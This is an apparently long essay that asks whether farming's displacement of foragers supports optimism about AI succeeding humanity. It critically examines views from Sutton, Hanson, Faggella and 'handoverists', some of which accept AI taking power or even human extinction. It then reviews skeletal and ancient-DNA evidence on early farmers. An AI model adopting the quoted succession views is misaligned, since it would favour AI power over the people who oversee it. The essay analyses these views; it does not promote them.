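# Does the shift from foraging to farming support optimism about AI succeeding humanity?

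## The argument from farming to AI

For most of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, everyone was a forager, living mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food. About 12,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, some foragers in the Fertile Crescent (the arc of land from the Levant through southeastern Turkey to western Iran) began to sow cereals and pulses. Over the next few thousand years, people there also began herding goats, sheep, cattle and pigs. This change is called the agricultural transition. It happened independently in several other regions. People domesticated rice and millet in China, squash and then maize in Mexico, and other crops in the Andes, New Guinea, eastern North America and Africa south of the Sahara, in some of these places only about 5,000 years ago.

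The shift to farming was slow. In the Fertile Crescent, people tended wild cereals for a thousand years or more before the plants evolved into forms that needed farmers to reseed them. Farming reached Greece about 8,500 years ago and Britain about 6,000 years ago. It spread at an average of roughly one kilometre a year, with halts that lasted centuries. Foragers still occupied Australia, most of the Arctic and much of western North America when European colonists arrived.

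The world's population grew just as gradually. Estimates for the start of the transition range from about one million to ten million. The population reached about 250 million by the year 1, a billion by the early nineteenth century, and eight billion in 2022. If the starting figure was five million, growth up to the year 1 averaged about 0.04 percent a year, which doubles a population about every 1,800 years. A village of a hundred people growing at that rate would have gained one person per generation.

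### Who welcomes succession

Some writers expect AI to do to humans roughly what farmers did to foragers, and this doesn't trouble them much. *Succession* means that AI replaces humans as the beings who mainly decide what happens in the world, whether or not humans survive. The *succession analogy* is the argument that AI will be to humans what farmers were to foragers, and that this is a reason for optimism.

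Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for his work on programs that learn by trial and error, welcomes succession without arguing from farming. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues in four steps that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

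The four steps don't bear on whether succession would be good, a question Sutton treats separately. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it, though he grants that it could turn out badly. Patel accepted the four steps but questioned the optimism. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that people would want to know which kind they were being asked to support. In reply, Sutton warned against feeling entitled because one was "here first", which is exactly the claim a displaced forager would make. He also said that change should be voluntary, not imposed. It's not obvious how to reconcile these two replies if the people who were there first say no. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the interviewer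 asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, and he began his answer, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

Others hold similar views. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes attending an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wanted his guests to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came. Faggella argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans may not be its best carrier. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that humans should merge with AI, and that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought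 it acceptable for no humans to survive, because AIs have learned from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

A milder position has more adherents. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, separates people who would accept human extinction from "handoverists", who want humans to survive in comfort while an AI they trust sets the direction of civilisation. Both outcomes are succession in the sense given above. Teslo met few of the former in San Francisco and an alarming number of the latter. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. (Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had rejected the idea the week before. Williams, as his title suggests, was not persuaded.)

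### Robin Hanson's version

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, relies on the farming precedent more than any other writer. In Info-Tech's 2026 interview *Robin Hanson*, he says that foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers, and industrialists replaced farmers. Each time, in his account, the new form became more capable and came to run the world, leaving everyone else at its mercy. He expects AI to come next, and he advises those who belong to the old form to switch over and join the new world as best they can.

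Hanson also argues that humanity was heading for successors with "unaligned" values even without AI, which separates him from most people who worry about AI. In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he starts from three assumptions: human culture is very plastic, cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If all three hold, people born in the future will soon have values that living people would find alien, some of them will arrive while today's people are still alive, and they will be the stronger side in any conflict. He restated the argument in *AI is Acceleration*, published on the same blog in early 2026. He wrote that descendants have always changed their priorities over their ancestors' objections and have always become powerful enough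 to win most conflicts with them. In his view, to stop AI from doing the same, ancestors would need powers over their descendants that no generation has ever had.

Hanson means the word "descendants" literally. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), he argues that most of what humans pass on is now cultural, that developers are building human culture, such as law, markets, friendship and laughter, into AIs, and that AIs will pass it on to the AIs they build. On this view, fearing AI as a rival is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours indulging one's offspring, even strange ones.

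In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson names two strategies that have long worked for people on the losing side. One is to join the winners early, if necessary by spreading one's clan across different groups so that someone is in the winning one. The other is to own things. He says English landowners could have insured themselves against the Industrial Revolution by buying into factories, but they mostly held on to their fields. Property only helps if the winners respect it, and Hanson uses the example of retirees to argue that they would have reason to. Workers could kill retirees and take their savings, but he thinks they don't mainly because everyone shares the same law, finance and government, and anyone who destroyed those institutions to rob one group would have to wonder which group would be next. AIs that shared institutions with humans would have the same reason to leave human property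 alone.

Hanson's 2023 Overcoming Bias post imagines older minds retiring to some margin to live off their investments, but he calls such hopes "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. His argument also doesn't depend on displaced foragers having fared well. When he discusses them, he counts how many joined the shift to farming and doesn't consider how the rest lived.

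### The argument in five steps

To get from Hanson's prediction to optimism takes a longer argument, something like this:

1. Farming displaced foraging over most of the world.
2. The outcome was good.
3. The foragers whom farming displaced fared tolerably, or consented.
4. AI resembles farming in the relevant respects.
5. So succession by AI is probably good.

Hanson clearly holds (1). He also holds (4), at least in the sense that he sees one pattern in both cases, though he would add that descent matters more than resemblance. He is more guarded about (2) than his reputation suggests. In the 2023 post he only considers what follows if long-term change has been good on net. In the interview he says he wants a future humanity that grows in capacity and extent, made up of beings about as content as most humans have ever been, or with lives as meaningful. By that test, the growth from a few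 million people to eight billion counts heavily in farming's favour, so long as the added lives were not much worse than the old ones.

Premise (3) is the one the optimist has to supply. Hanson offers very little support for it, and his views on consent mostly count against it. He thinks that if people had really understood the changes ahead of them, they would have voted against most of them, and he credits progress partly to their ignorance. He comes closest to consent in the interview, when he says that people who cling to the old ways, lose, and then complain had "a choice to be included". Perhaps some did, depending on whether anyone offered to include them.

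He also estimates that the spread of farming was "more like a 50-50 thing", with about half of it due to farmers moving into an area and about half to locals whom they turned into farmers. He infers that a large fraction of the forager world joined the farming one. This doesn't follow, because the estimate describes the make-up of the resulting farming population, while premise (3) depends on the share of foragers who joined it. Suppose 1,000 incoming farmers recruited 1,000 locals. If the area had held 1,000 foragers, all of them joined. If it had held 5,000, only one in five did. In both cases, half of the resulting farmers are locals.

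An optimist could drop (3) by judging outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On that view, a few million displaced foragers weigh little against the many billions of people who came later. But "good" in the conclusion then means good in total, which is compatible with every human alive today faring terribly. This version also needs the successors to have lives that go well for them. That was clearly possible for farmers, who were people, but it is an open question whether it is possible for AI. Hanson himself says in Overcoming Bias that there is almost no data on which physical systems are conscious.

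### The opposite reading

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that farming and industry were good in the long run but denies that this should have mattered to anyone living through them. Agriculture brought more food and then, by the post's account, around ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives (a claim that skeletons can partly test), while the powerful gained from larger populations and larger wars. Industry brought about a century of pollution, disease and dangerous work before ordinary people benefited. If AI follows this pattern, its bad phase may be shorter still, but even a short phase would be terrible if it included engineered plagues or nuclear war. The post gives two-to-one odds that, if AI leads to a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it was clearly harmful for some period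 along the way.

The evidence is thin in places, as the author acknowledges. To look beyond agriculture and industry, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history, which added writing, metallurgy, and a combined case of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When asked a neutral question about near-term effects, ChatGPT listed benefits. It listed harms only after a second question, which the author admits was leading. The three added cases are therefore weak evidence, and the argument rests mainly on agriculture and industry. The author also concedes that AI might belong with the appearance of new species rather than with technologies. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control seem to be exceptions that helped people from the start. The proposed explanation is that directly useful things help at once, while technologies that change production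 and coordination tend to strengthen the powerful first. That seems plausible, and it would put AI in the second group.

One commenter under the post objected that the averages are misleading, since by the year 1000 there were probably more well-off people than there had been people of any kind in 10,000 BC. The reply was that this is little comfort to someone alive now who faces a worse life. Neither is factually mistaken, but the commenter is counting the well-off people who live later, while the reply is about people alive now.

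### Adopters, displaced foragers and descendants

This section distinguishes three groups. *Adopters* were foragers who took up farming themselves. *Displaced foragers* lost their land or way of life to farmers, herders or the states these newcomers built. *Descendants* are people born later into farming and industrial societies, including nearly everyone who has written about the subject.

People who call the agricultural transition a good thing are generally thinking of recent descendants, since antibiotics and literacy came some four hundred generations after the first fields. The ten thousand years of bad health that the LessWrong author describes fell on adopters and on the descendants who lived before modern medicine. Premise (3) is only about displaced foragers, and neither body of evidence bears directly on them. Neither the health of early farmers nor the education of their descendants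 shows what happened to the people who used to hunt on that land.

Hanson treats AIs as the descendants in this comparison. Living humans cannot fill that role because they have already been born. This matters more because he expects the transition to be fast. In the Info-Tech interview he puts the doubling time of humanity's capacity at a quarter of a million years among foragers 20,000 years ago, a thousand years among farmers and twenty years in the last century, and he imagines a month or less in an economy of emulated minds. At that pace, the people who start the transition would live through most of it, whereas no forager lived to see how farming turned out.

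Humans might be adopters, like the foragers who took up farming. A forager who wanted to farm already had the right body and mind for it and needed seed, land and a few seasons' practice. A human would have to become something like an AI, by merging with machines or uploading a copy of the brain. Plenty of people want this. Émile Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that the label hides how many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but favour replacement by posthumans, whom they expect to be transformed versions of themselves. But the opportunity to merge may be brief or may never come. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* uses chess as an example. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. On this argument, AI will already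 have surpassed merged humans by the time merging is technically possible.

Hanson expects wages to fall to the cost of running an AI, well below what a human needs to live on, so people who own little would depend on what others chose to give them. Their position looks most like that of displaced foragers, and hopes of "peaceful disempowerment" (Matthew Barnett's term for humans losing most of their relative power without violence, impoverishment or loss of rights) are in effect hopes that this group can do well. Hanson's reasoning about retirees gives some cause for doubt. He says that shared law and finance protect the weaker party, and that AIs with separate institutions would start to ask what humans were doing for them. Foragers and the farmers who moved in among them began with no shared law or property system.

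## What skeletons show about the first farmers' health

The claim that farming brought ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives comes mainly from bioarchaeology, the study of past health, diet and violence from human remains. The first farmers lived thousands of years before writing, so their bones and teeth are nearly all the evidence we have. A typical study takes skeletons from before and after farming arrived in a region and counts the marks left by hunger and illness. Specialists mostly agree on how to do the counting, but they have argued since 1992 about what the counts imply about the living population.

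### What bones and teeth record

Adult height depends partly on genes and partly on childhood nutrition and health. A child who is often hungry or ill has less energy for growth and may never catch up. Bioarchaeologists measure the long bones, usually the thighbone, and estimate height from their length with a standard equation. This works for most reasonably complete adult skeletons, which helps explain why height dominates this literature. But inherited differences account for about 80 percent of the variation in height within many modern populations, according to Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*. If a genetically shorter people moves into a region, average height falls there even though no child has gone hungry.

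Tooth crowns form in childhood, and the body never rebuilds them. When something interrupts the cells that lay down enamel, it leaves a permanent horizontal groove called linear enamel hypoplasia. *Cortical Bone Loss in Barcelona Across Time* (2026) lists malnutrition, infection, lack of vitamin D, injury, poisoning and hereditary disorders among the possible causes. A groove is therefore good evidence that a child went through a period of physical stress, but it doesn't reliably identify the cause.

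Skulls can have patches of tiny holes, either in the roof of the eye sockets (cribra orbitalia) or on the vault (porotic hyperostosis). These form when the marrow inside the bone expands, as it does in some anaemias, and archaeologists usually take them as signs of poor diet, parasites or chronic infection. Doctors hardly ever look for them in living people, so *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (2025) argues that either archaeologists have been overinterpreting the holes or medicine has been missing a warning sign. The study found such lesions in living people who both forage and farm, and childhood lesions predicted markers of immune function in adults, which favours the view that medicine has been missing a warning sign.

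Tooth decay, or caries, is the indicator most closely tied to farming, because mouth bacteria turn starch and sugar into acid. It also depends on saliva, fluoride in the water, how sticky the food is, and grit, which can wear a tooth down before a cavity takes hold. *Life and death in Trypillia times* (2024) describes human remains from Kosenivka, a Ukrainian settlement of about 3700 BC where people ate a lot of wheat. An older adult's upper jaw had four surviving teeth, none decayed. Four teeth are very little evidence, but they show that people can eat a cereal diet and still have teeth without decay.

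Long infections sometimes inflame the membrane around a bone, which then deposits a rough new layer on the surface. Most of the infections that kill small children end too quickly to leave this mark, whether the child dies or recovers. But common illnesses do leave traces in a few parts of the skeleton. Hila May of Tel Aviv University and her colleagues looked for signs of repeated infection on the inner wall of the middle ear in people buried in the Levant over the past 15,000 years. Archaeology magazine reported that the share with chronic ear infections fell from nearly 70 percent among foragers to 55 percent in the early Neolithic, when farming began, then rose to 80 percent several thousand years later, about 6,000 years ago.

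Researchers estimate workload from arthritis in the joints and from the ridges where muscles attach to bone. Eshed, Gopher and colleagues, in *Musculoskeletal Stress Markers in Natufian Hunter-Gatherers and Neolithic Farmers in the Levant*, found heavier loads on the arms of farmers than on those of the Natufians, the foragers who lived in the same region just before them. Farmers' leg bones, however, are often weaker than foragers', and researchers used to conclude that farmers moved around less. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024) disputes this. Living farmers are generally active, sometimes more so than foragers. Among the Agta of the Philippines, for example, more time spent farming is associated with less leisure. Weak bones may therefore have more to do with how the body allocates scarce energy than with inactivity.

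### The case for a decline

Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos asked specialists to compare the health of foragers and farmers region by region. The resulting book, *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), reported that health declined in 19 of 21 societies. Until the 1980s, many scholars had reasoned that health must have improved because population exploded after the agricultural transition. Most of the book's chapters covered the Americas, where the usual staple was maize, which is poor in several nutrients. A follow-up volume, *Ancient Health* (2007), edited by Cohen and Gillian Crane-Kramer, added regions that the first had missed, including Thailand, where a decline was hard to find.

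Mummert, Esche and colleagues (2011), in *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition*, reviewed the studies of height published since 1984. Most found that people became shorter as they relied more on crops, and this held on every continent the review covered, regardless of when farming began. The suggested causes are seasonal hunger, dependence on a single crop, crop disease, inequality, trade, and the infections that spread in denser settlements. Mummert called the pattern "broad and consistent" in Emory University's account of the work, *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (Clark, 2011). The pattern is common, but a tally of studies doesn't show how much height people lost, and it counts a study of thirty skeletons the same as one of three hundred.

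Estimates of how much shorter the first farmers were vary a lot. Older comparisons, which Marciniak and colleagues summarise, put early farmers in western Europe below the preceding foragers by about 8 centimetres among women and 14 among men. In the eastern Mediterranean, the gaps were 11 centimetres among women and 8 among men. Fourteen centimetres is roughly the gap today between the average man and the average woman in many countries, and it would be surprising if diet and disease accounted for all of it.

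Genes are an obvious possible explanation for the decline in height, because many of Europe's early farmers descended from immigrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) used ancient people's DNA to predict their height. Predicted height was high for European foragers and dropped sharply when farming arrived. If these predictions are right, some of the well-known decline happened because one population replaced another.

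Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by using bones and DNA from the same individuals. They studied 167 European adults who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, including 23 from before the Neolithic and 46 from the Neolithic itself. They estimated each person's actual height from the long bones and calculated a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with height in modern Europeans. They then tested whether people from each period were taller or shorter than their scores predicted.

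Women's average measured height fell from 157.3 centimetres before the Neolithic to 151.0 during it, and men's fell from 168.6 to 164.5. After the genetic adjustment, Neolithic people were still 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected relative to earlier people, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Heights then rose relative to prediction in each later period, and Iron Age people stood 3.3 centimetres above the Neolithic level, though the sample included only seven of them. If this is right, farming stunted its early practitioners in Europe, which was a serious harm, but the effect had mostly worn off within a few thousand years rather than lasting ten thousand.

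The result is fragile, though. The polygenic score explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height in this sample, so adjusting for it leaves much of the genetic difference in place. When the team added broader measures of ancestry to the model, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, with a 12 percent probability of arising by chance. The team considers this an overcorrection, because ancestry and the score partly measure the same thing, but advises caution until there are more skeletons. An earlier, much larger comparison by Cox and colleagues used 1,159 skeletons and 1,071 DNA samples, mostly from different people. It found hardly any change in actual or predicted height between Europe's last foragers and first farmers, which contradicts both the Iberian finding on genes and the general finding on bones.

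Other European samples tend to show a decline in health. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adults from central and southeastern Europe and found that early farmers were small and that body size took about 6,000 years to recover. Early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies too, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023). Teeth from the Nile valley show a similar decline and recovery. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (2025) reviews work in which the share of people in the valley with enamel defects rose from about 40 to 70 percent when farming began, and was back to about 40 percent in Nubia some time after 1800 BC.

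In Europe and along the Nile, the first farmers' children probably grew up in worse conditions than foragers' children had. A height loss of a few centimetres is more plausible than a loss of ten.

### Where the decline is hard to find

Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) have the largest data set so far, with 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions, in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*. They ordered the skeletons by date instead of sorting them into "foragers" and "farmers", because many communities both foraged and farmed for thousands of years. In most regions, people's average body size had begun to fall before farming began. Across the whole sample, average height was lowest between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago and then rose.

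The regions differ too much for a global average to be very informative. In southern Europe, height fell between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, roughly in line with the standard account. In South Asia, it fell throughout the last 10,000 years, even though most people there have depended on farming only for the last 4,000. Height hardly changed in China, except for a late fall among women, and showed no clear trend along the Nile. In central and northern Europe, people grew taller at about the time gene variants that let adults digest milk were spreading. Stock and colleagues suspect that milk was the reason, but they call the evidence preliminary. Migration from the steppe might explain the increase just as well, since it may have brought genes for height.

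The Levant matters most here because farming started there. Men's height fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago and then held steady for 6,000 years, while women's was fairly stable throughout. Stock and colleagues treat the fall as a decline that came before farming. Most of it probably did, but its last 3,000 years overlap with the first cultivation, so farming may have contributed. Sorting skeletons by date also hides any difference between foragers and farmers who lived in the same region at the same time, as in much of Europe, because it averages them together.

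*Paleopathology and the origin of agriculture in the Levant* (Eshed, Gopher and colleagues, 2010) compared 200 Natufian skeletons with those of Neolithic farmers from the same region. The farmers had more of the lesions that infections leave. Arthritis below the skull was about equally rare, at 3.0 percent among the Natufians and 2.5 percent among the farmers, but skull injuries appeared in 9 of 54 Natufians and only 1 of 34 farmers. *Tooth wear and dental pathology at the advent of agriculture* (Eshed, Gopher and Hershkovitz, 2005), which examined 1,160 Natufian and 804 Neolithic teeth, also found mixed results. The Natufians had more worn teeth and nearly twice as much gum disease (36.4 against 19 percent), while the farmers had more tartar. Decay was uncommon in both groups.

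The difference may be small partly because the Natufians already lived much like farmers. They gathered and ground wild cereals, and many of them stayed in one place for much of the year. If settling down, rather than farming, harmed people's health, the harm came before farming, and a comparison that starts with the Natufians will miss it. The decline in men's height that began 20,000 years ago fits this explanation, but it also fits several others.

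Rice farmers in Southeast Asia are the best-known exception to the standard account. Nancy Tayles, Kate Domett and Karen Nelsen reported in 2000 that tooth decay did not increase with rice growing in prehistoric Thailand, as it often had with maize in the Americas. Rice seems to cause less decay than maize. People there also kept fishing, hunting and gathering wild plants long after they began farming, so they never depended on one crop as many maize farmers did.

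Even maize could have mixed effects. In *In the shadow of Moundville*, Shuler, Hodge and colleagues studied 11 sites in the Tombigbee valley of Alabama and Mississippi, from AD 500 to 1200. As people farmed more intensively, mothers weaned earlier, and marks of childhood stress suggest that infants suffered for it, but those who survived to adulthood seem to have been better off than earlier adults. It is hard to tell from skeletons alone whether this was because food had improved or because only the tougher children had survived.

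### The osteological paradox

James Wood and three colleagues made this difficulty famous in their 1992 paper *The Osteological Paradox*. They argued that the skeletons in a cemetery don't represent the living population. The ten-year-olds in it are the ones who died at ten, and they were probably frailer than the ten-year-olds who survived. Wood and colleagues called this selective mortality. It would be manageable if everyone started out equally frail, but people differ in frailty in ways that leave no trace on bone.

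Lesions are also hard to interpret because they take time to form. Suppose that 60 out of 100 children catch the same severe illness in each of two villages. In the first, 40 of the sick die within weeks, before their bones can react, and 20 survive with scars. In the second, 10 die quickly and 50 survive with scars. The illness killed four times as many children in the first village, but an archaeologist who later digs up everyone from both will find scars on 20 percent of the first village and 50 percent of the second, and might well conclude that the second was sicker.

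If the first village represents foragers and the second represents farmers, the evidence from 19 out of 21 societies looks less conclusive. Farmers may have more lesions because more of their sick children survived. Height is open to the same doubt. Vercellotti, Justus and colleagues (2014) point out that a population may be tall because harsh conditions killed the small and weak in childhood. Cohen rejected this whole line of argument and continued to hold that illness rose and life expectancy fell with farming.

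The most recent synthesis is McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), *From Optimism to Opportunity*, which came out of a workshop of bioarchaeologists and philosophers. They agree with Wood that healthier populations can leave sicker-looking skeletons. They criticize their colleagues, who have cited the paradox more than 2,500 times but, in their view, have mostly just mentioned it and carried on as before. They also note that researchers tend to bring it up only when a result is surprising. Claiming only that one group had more lesions than another doesn't help much, because the groups can differ in hidden frailty too.

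One way to work out what a lesion indicates is to separate active lesions from healed ones. In medieval London, according to work that McFadden and colleagues review, people with active lesions on the surface of their bones died younger than their peers, while people with healed ones lived longer, so a healed lesion there was practically a sign of resilience. Another way is to check whether people with a given mark died earlier than people without it. Among Ancestral Puebloans in the American Southwest, those with enamel defects did, which supports the older view that the defects indicate real and lasting harm. Lesions can therefore still be useful evidence despite the paradox, but researchers have to establish what a lesion meant in each population before they use it to compare foragers with farmers, and most of the classic studies didn't do this.

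Marciniak and colleagues' sample shows that indicators of health can conflict sharply. Of 18 Neolithic people whose skulls and teeth were complete enough to check, 14 had at least one kind of lesion. So did 12 of 13 Bronze Age people, although people had regained much of the lost height by then. Porous skulls were common and enamel defects fairly rare in the Neolithic, while the reverse was true in the Bronze Age. People with lesions were only about a centimetre shorter than expected, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If all these marks tracked a single quantity called "health", they ought to agree better than this. Height might reflect diet while skull lesions reflect infection, or the samples might be too small.

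### More births and more deaths

Even if the first farmers were no healthier than foragers, and possibly less healthy, their numbers grew, apparently because women had more children. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, a French demographer, called this rise in fertility the *Neolithic demographic transition* and found it by counting young skeletons. Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006) reports that the proportion of immature skeletons in European cemeteries rose by 20 to 30 percent over 500 to 700 years around the arrival of farming. Bocquet-Appel and Stephan Naji then found the same pattern in 60 prehistoric American cemeteries. *When the world's population took off* (2011) estimates that fertility rose by about two births per woman. The increase is plausible because a settled mother doesn't have to carry a toddler between camps and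 can wean it early onto porridge, so she can have the next baby sooner.

It may seem perverse to conclude from a cemetery full of children that births had gone up, when the natural inference is that more children were dying. A made-up population shows why the natural inference can be wrong. Suppose that 40 percent of people die at age 2 and the other 60 percent at age 50. If the population is stationary, with the same number of births every year, the mean age at death is

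0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 50 = 30.8 years.

Now let the population grow by 1 percent a year while everyone's chances stay exactly the same. The people who die at 50 this year were born fifty years ago, when there were only about 61 percent as many births as now. The children who die at 2 were born two years ago, when there were 98 percent as many. There are therefore fewer old people to bury, relative to the number of children, and the mean age at death becomes

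(0.4 × 0.98 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.607 × 50) ÷ (0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.607) ≈ 25.1 years.

An archaeologist who took mean age at death for life expectancy would conclude that farming had shortened lives by almost six years, although it hadn't shortened them at all. The share of child skeletons also rises from 40 to about 52 percent, a relative increase of the same order as the one Bocquet-Appel found. (His measure leaves out children under five, whose bones often don't survive.) This is why he treats young skeletons as evidence about births, and why a low average age in a farming cemetery is weak evidence that farmers died younger.

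How much this matters depends on how fast a population was growing. At 0.04 percent a year, the world average between the start of farming and the year 1, the mean age at death in the same example is 30.6, which no archaeologist could distinguish from 30.8. The distortion is serious only for cemeteries from periods of fast growth, such as those of a young village with plenty of empty land around it. Early farming cemeteries may often date from such periods. But fast growth cannot explain low ages at death over thousands of years, because a population growing at 1 percent a year would be more than 20,000 times larger after a millennium.

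If 60 percent of children reach adulthood, as in the example, women need about 3.3 births each to replace the population. With Bocquet-Appel's two extra births and the same survival rate, the population would grow by 60 percent every generation, and five million people would become a billion in about three centuries. The population grew far more slowly than that, so deaths must have risen nearly as much as births. To keep a population roughly level on 5.3 births per woman, only about 38 percent of children can survive to have children of their own. Bocquet-Appel likewise writes in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition and its Consequences* that after an initial burst of growth, birth and death rates rose more or less together, and population growth settled just above zero.

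The 60 percent is an invented figure, and the two extra births are an estimate from cemeteries, with the usual problems. The conclusion doesn't depend much on either number. If fertility rose substantially and stayed up while populations grew very slowly, a larger share of people died before they could replace themselves, and in societies without medicine most of those would have been small children. This is perhaps the best reason to think farming made life worse for the people born into it, and it hardly relies on lesions. It is much weaker evidence about adults. A farmer who survived childhood may have lived about as long as a forager who did.

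Higher fertility also complicates the evidence from height. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that women's bodies may have used energy for having babies that would otherwise have gone into growth, and that fighting childhood infections may have used some of the same energy. If so, farmers' shorter stature would partly reflect higher fertility, not only hunger. Whether this counts as a decline in health depends partly on how health is defined, though the women who had the additional pregnancies might have considered it one.

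### Whose skeletons these are

Stock and colleagues describe the Levant and China as places where local people domesticated local plants and animals over thousands of years, without an abrupt change of population. Most of the farmers buried there were probably foragers who had taken up farming, or their descendants. These are also two of the regions where body size changed least. The Levantine farmers had more infections and worked their arms harder, and their young children may have died in greater numbers. But foragers who took up farming gradually, where they already lived, and could still hunt when the crop failed don't seem to have ruined their health by doing so.

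In much of Europe, the "before" skeletons belong to local foragers, while many of the "after" skeletons belong to descendants of immigrant farmers. A height gap of 4 centimetres between them is some evidence about how the farmers' children grew up, but not about what happened to the foragers, most of whom died before any farmers lived within a hundred kilometres.

Displaced foragers barely appear in these studies. People who lost their hunting grounds and went hungry beside farmers' fields are unlikely to have left large, well-dated cemeteries, and a group that was dying out left fewer skeletons with each generation. Those who joined a farming village were buried in its graveyard, so a researcher who sorts burials by period or grave style will count them as farmers. If better data showed that early farmers were taller and healthier than the foragers before them, that would support the optimist's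 premise (2), that the outcome was good, but not premise (3), since healthy farmers can still drive other people off their land.

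## What ancient DNA shows about the foragers farmers met

In 1973, archaeologists at Dragsholm in Denmark excavated a man buried with the grave goods of an early farmer. His bone chemistry shows that he also ate like one, so archaeologists studying skeletons would have counted him as a farmer. But *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports that his DNA matched that of the foragers who had lived in Denmark for thousands of years. He seems to have been a man of forager descent who took up farming during the short period when both peoples lived there.

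Researchers can use ancient DNA to recognise people like him and to estimate how much ancestry foragers contributed to the farming populations that followed. This bears on premise (3), about how displaced foragers fared. In much of Europe the local foragers contributed very little, though working out what that meant for them is harder than it looks.

### Estimating ancestry shares

An ancestry share is the fraction of a person's or population's genome that comes from a given earlier population. To estimate it, geneticists look at positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. Suppose that at one position 80 percent of early farmers' copies have the letter A, compared with 20 percent of foragers' copies, and that in a later population the figure is 68 percent. If the later population is a mixture with a farmer share of *s*, then

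0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.68, so *s* = 0.8.

A single position in the genome is nearly useless for estimating ancestry, because letter frequencies also drift by chance. Laboratories therefore test about 1.2 million positions, usually in DNA from a powdered sample of tooth or the dense bone around the inner ear. The standard program, qpAdm, uses a more robust version of the same idea. It measures how closely the mixed population and its possible ancestors are related to several outside groups, such as the Han Chinese and the Mbuti of central Africa, and finds the mixture that best reproduces the pattern. It also tests whether that mixture fits well enough to be believable.

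The test matters because the program produces percentages for any ancestors a researcher proposes. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, modelled a person who lived in Tunisia about 7,000 years ago. A mixture of local forager and European farmer ancestry fitted the data, but a mixture of local forager and Levantine ancestry did not. A mismatch as large as the second model's would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

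Geneticists can also estimate when two populations mixed by measuring the unbroken stretches of DNA inherited from each. A child of a farmer and a forager has whole chromosomes from each side. In every later generation, the chromosomes swap segments and these stretches get shorter, so after ten generations they are roughly a tenth as long as after one. The usual calculation treats all the mixing as a single event. If the mixing went on for centuries, the estimated date falls somewhere between its start and its end.

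A more serious limitation is that researchers rarely have DNA from the actual ancestors, so they use stand-ins. Foragers in western Europe were so genetically similar that those in Britain closely resembled a man from Luxembourg. A British farmer's "forager ancestry" may therefore come from foragers in Britain or from foragers the farmer's ancestors met on the continent centuries earlier.

### Migration or adoption

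For most of the twentieth century, archaeologists argued about whether farmers had moved into Europe (*demic diffusion*) or European foragers had learned to farm from their neighbours (*cultural diffusion*). If farmers moved in, ancestry should change when crops and livestock appear, whereas if only the practice spread, the same population should continue with new food and pots.

The speed at which farming spread is little help in working out how much foragers learned it from farmers. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farmers spreading across Europe and found that realistic amounts of learning hardly changed the pace of about one kilometre a year. But learning strongly affected ancestry, because small genetic contributions from foragers add up along the route.

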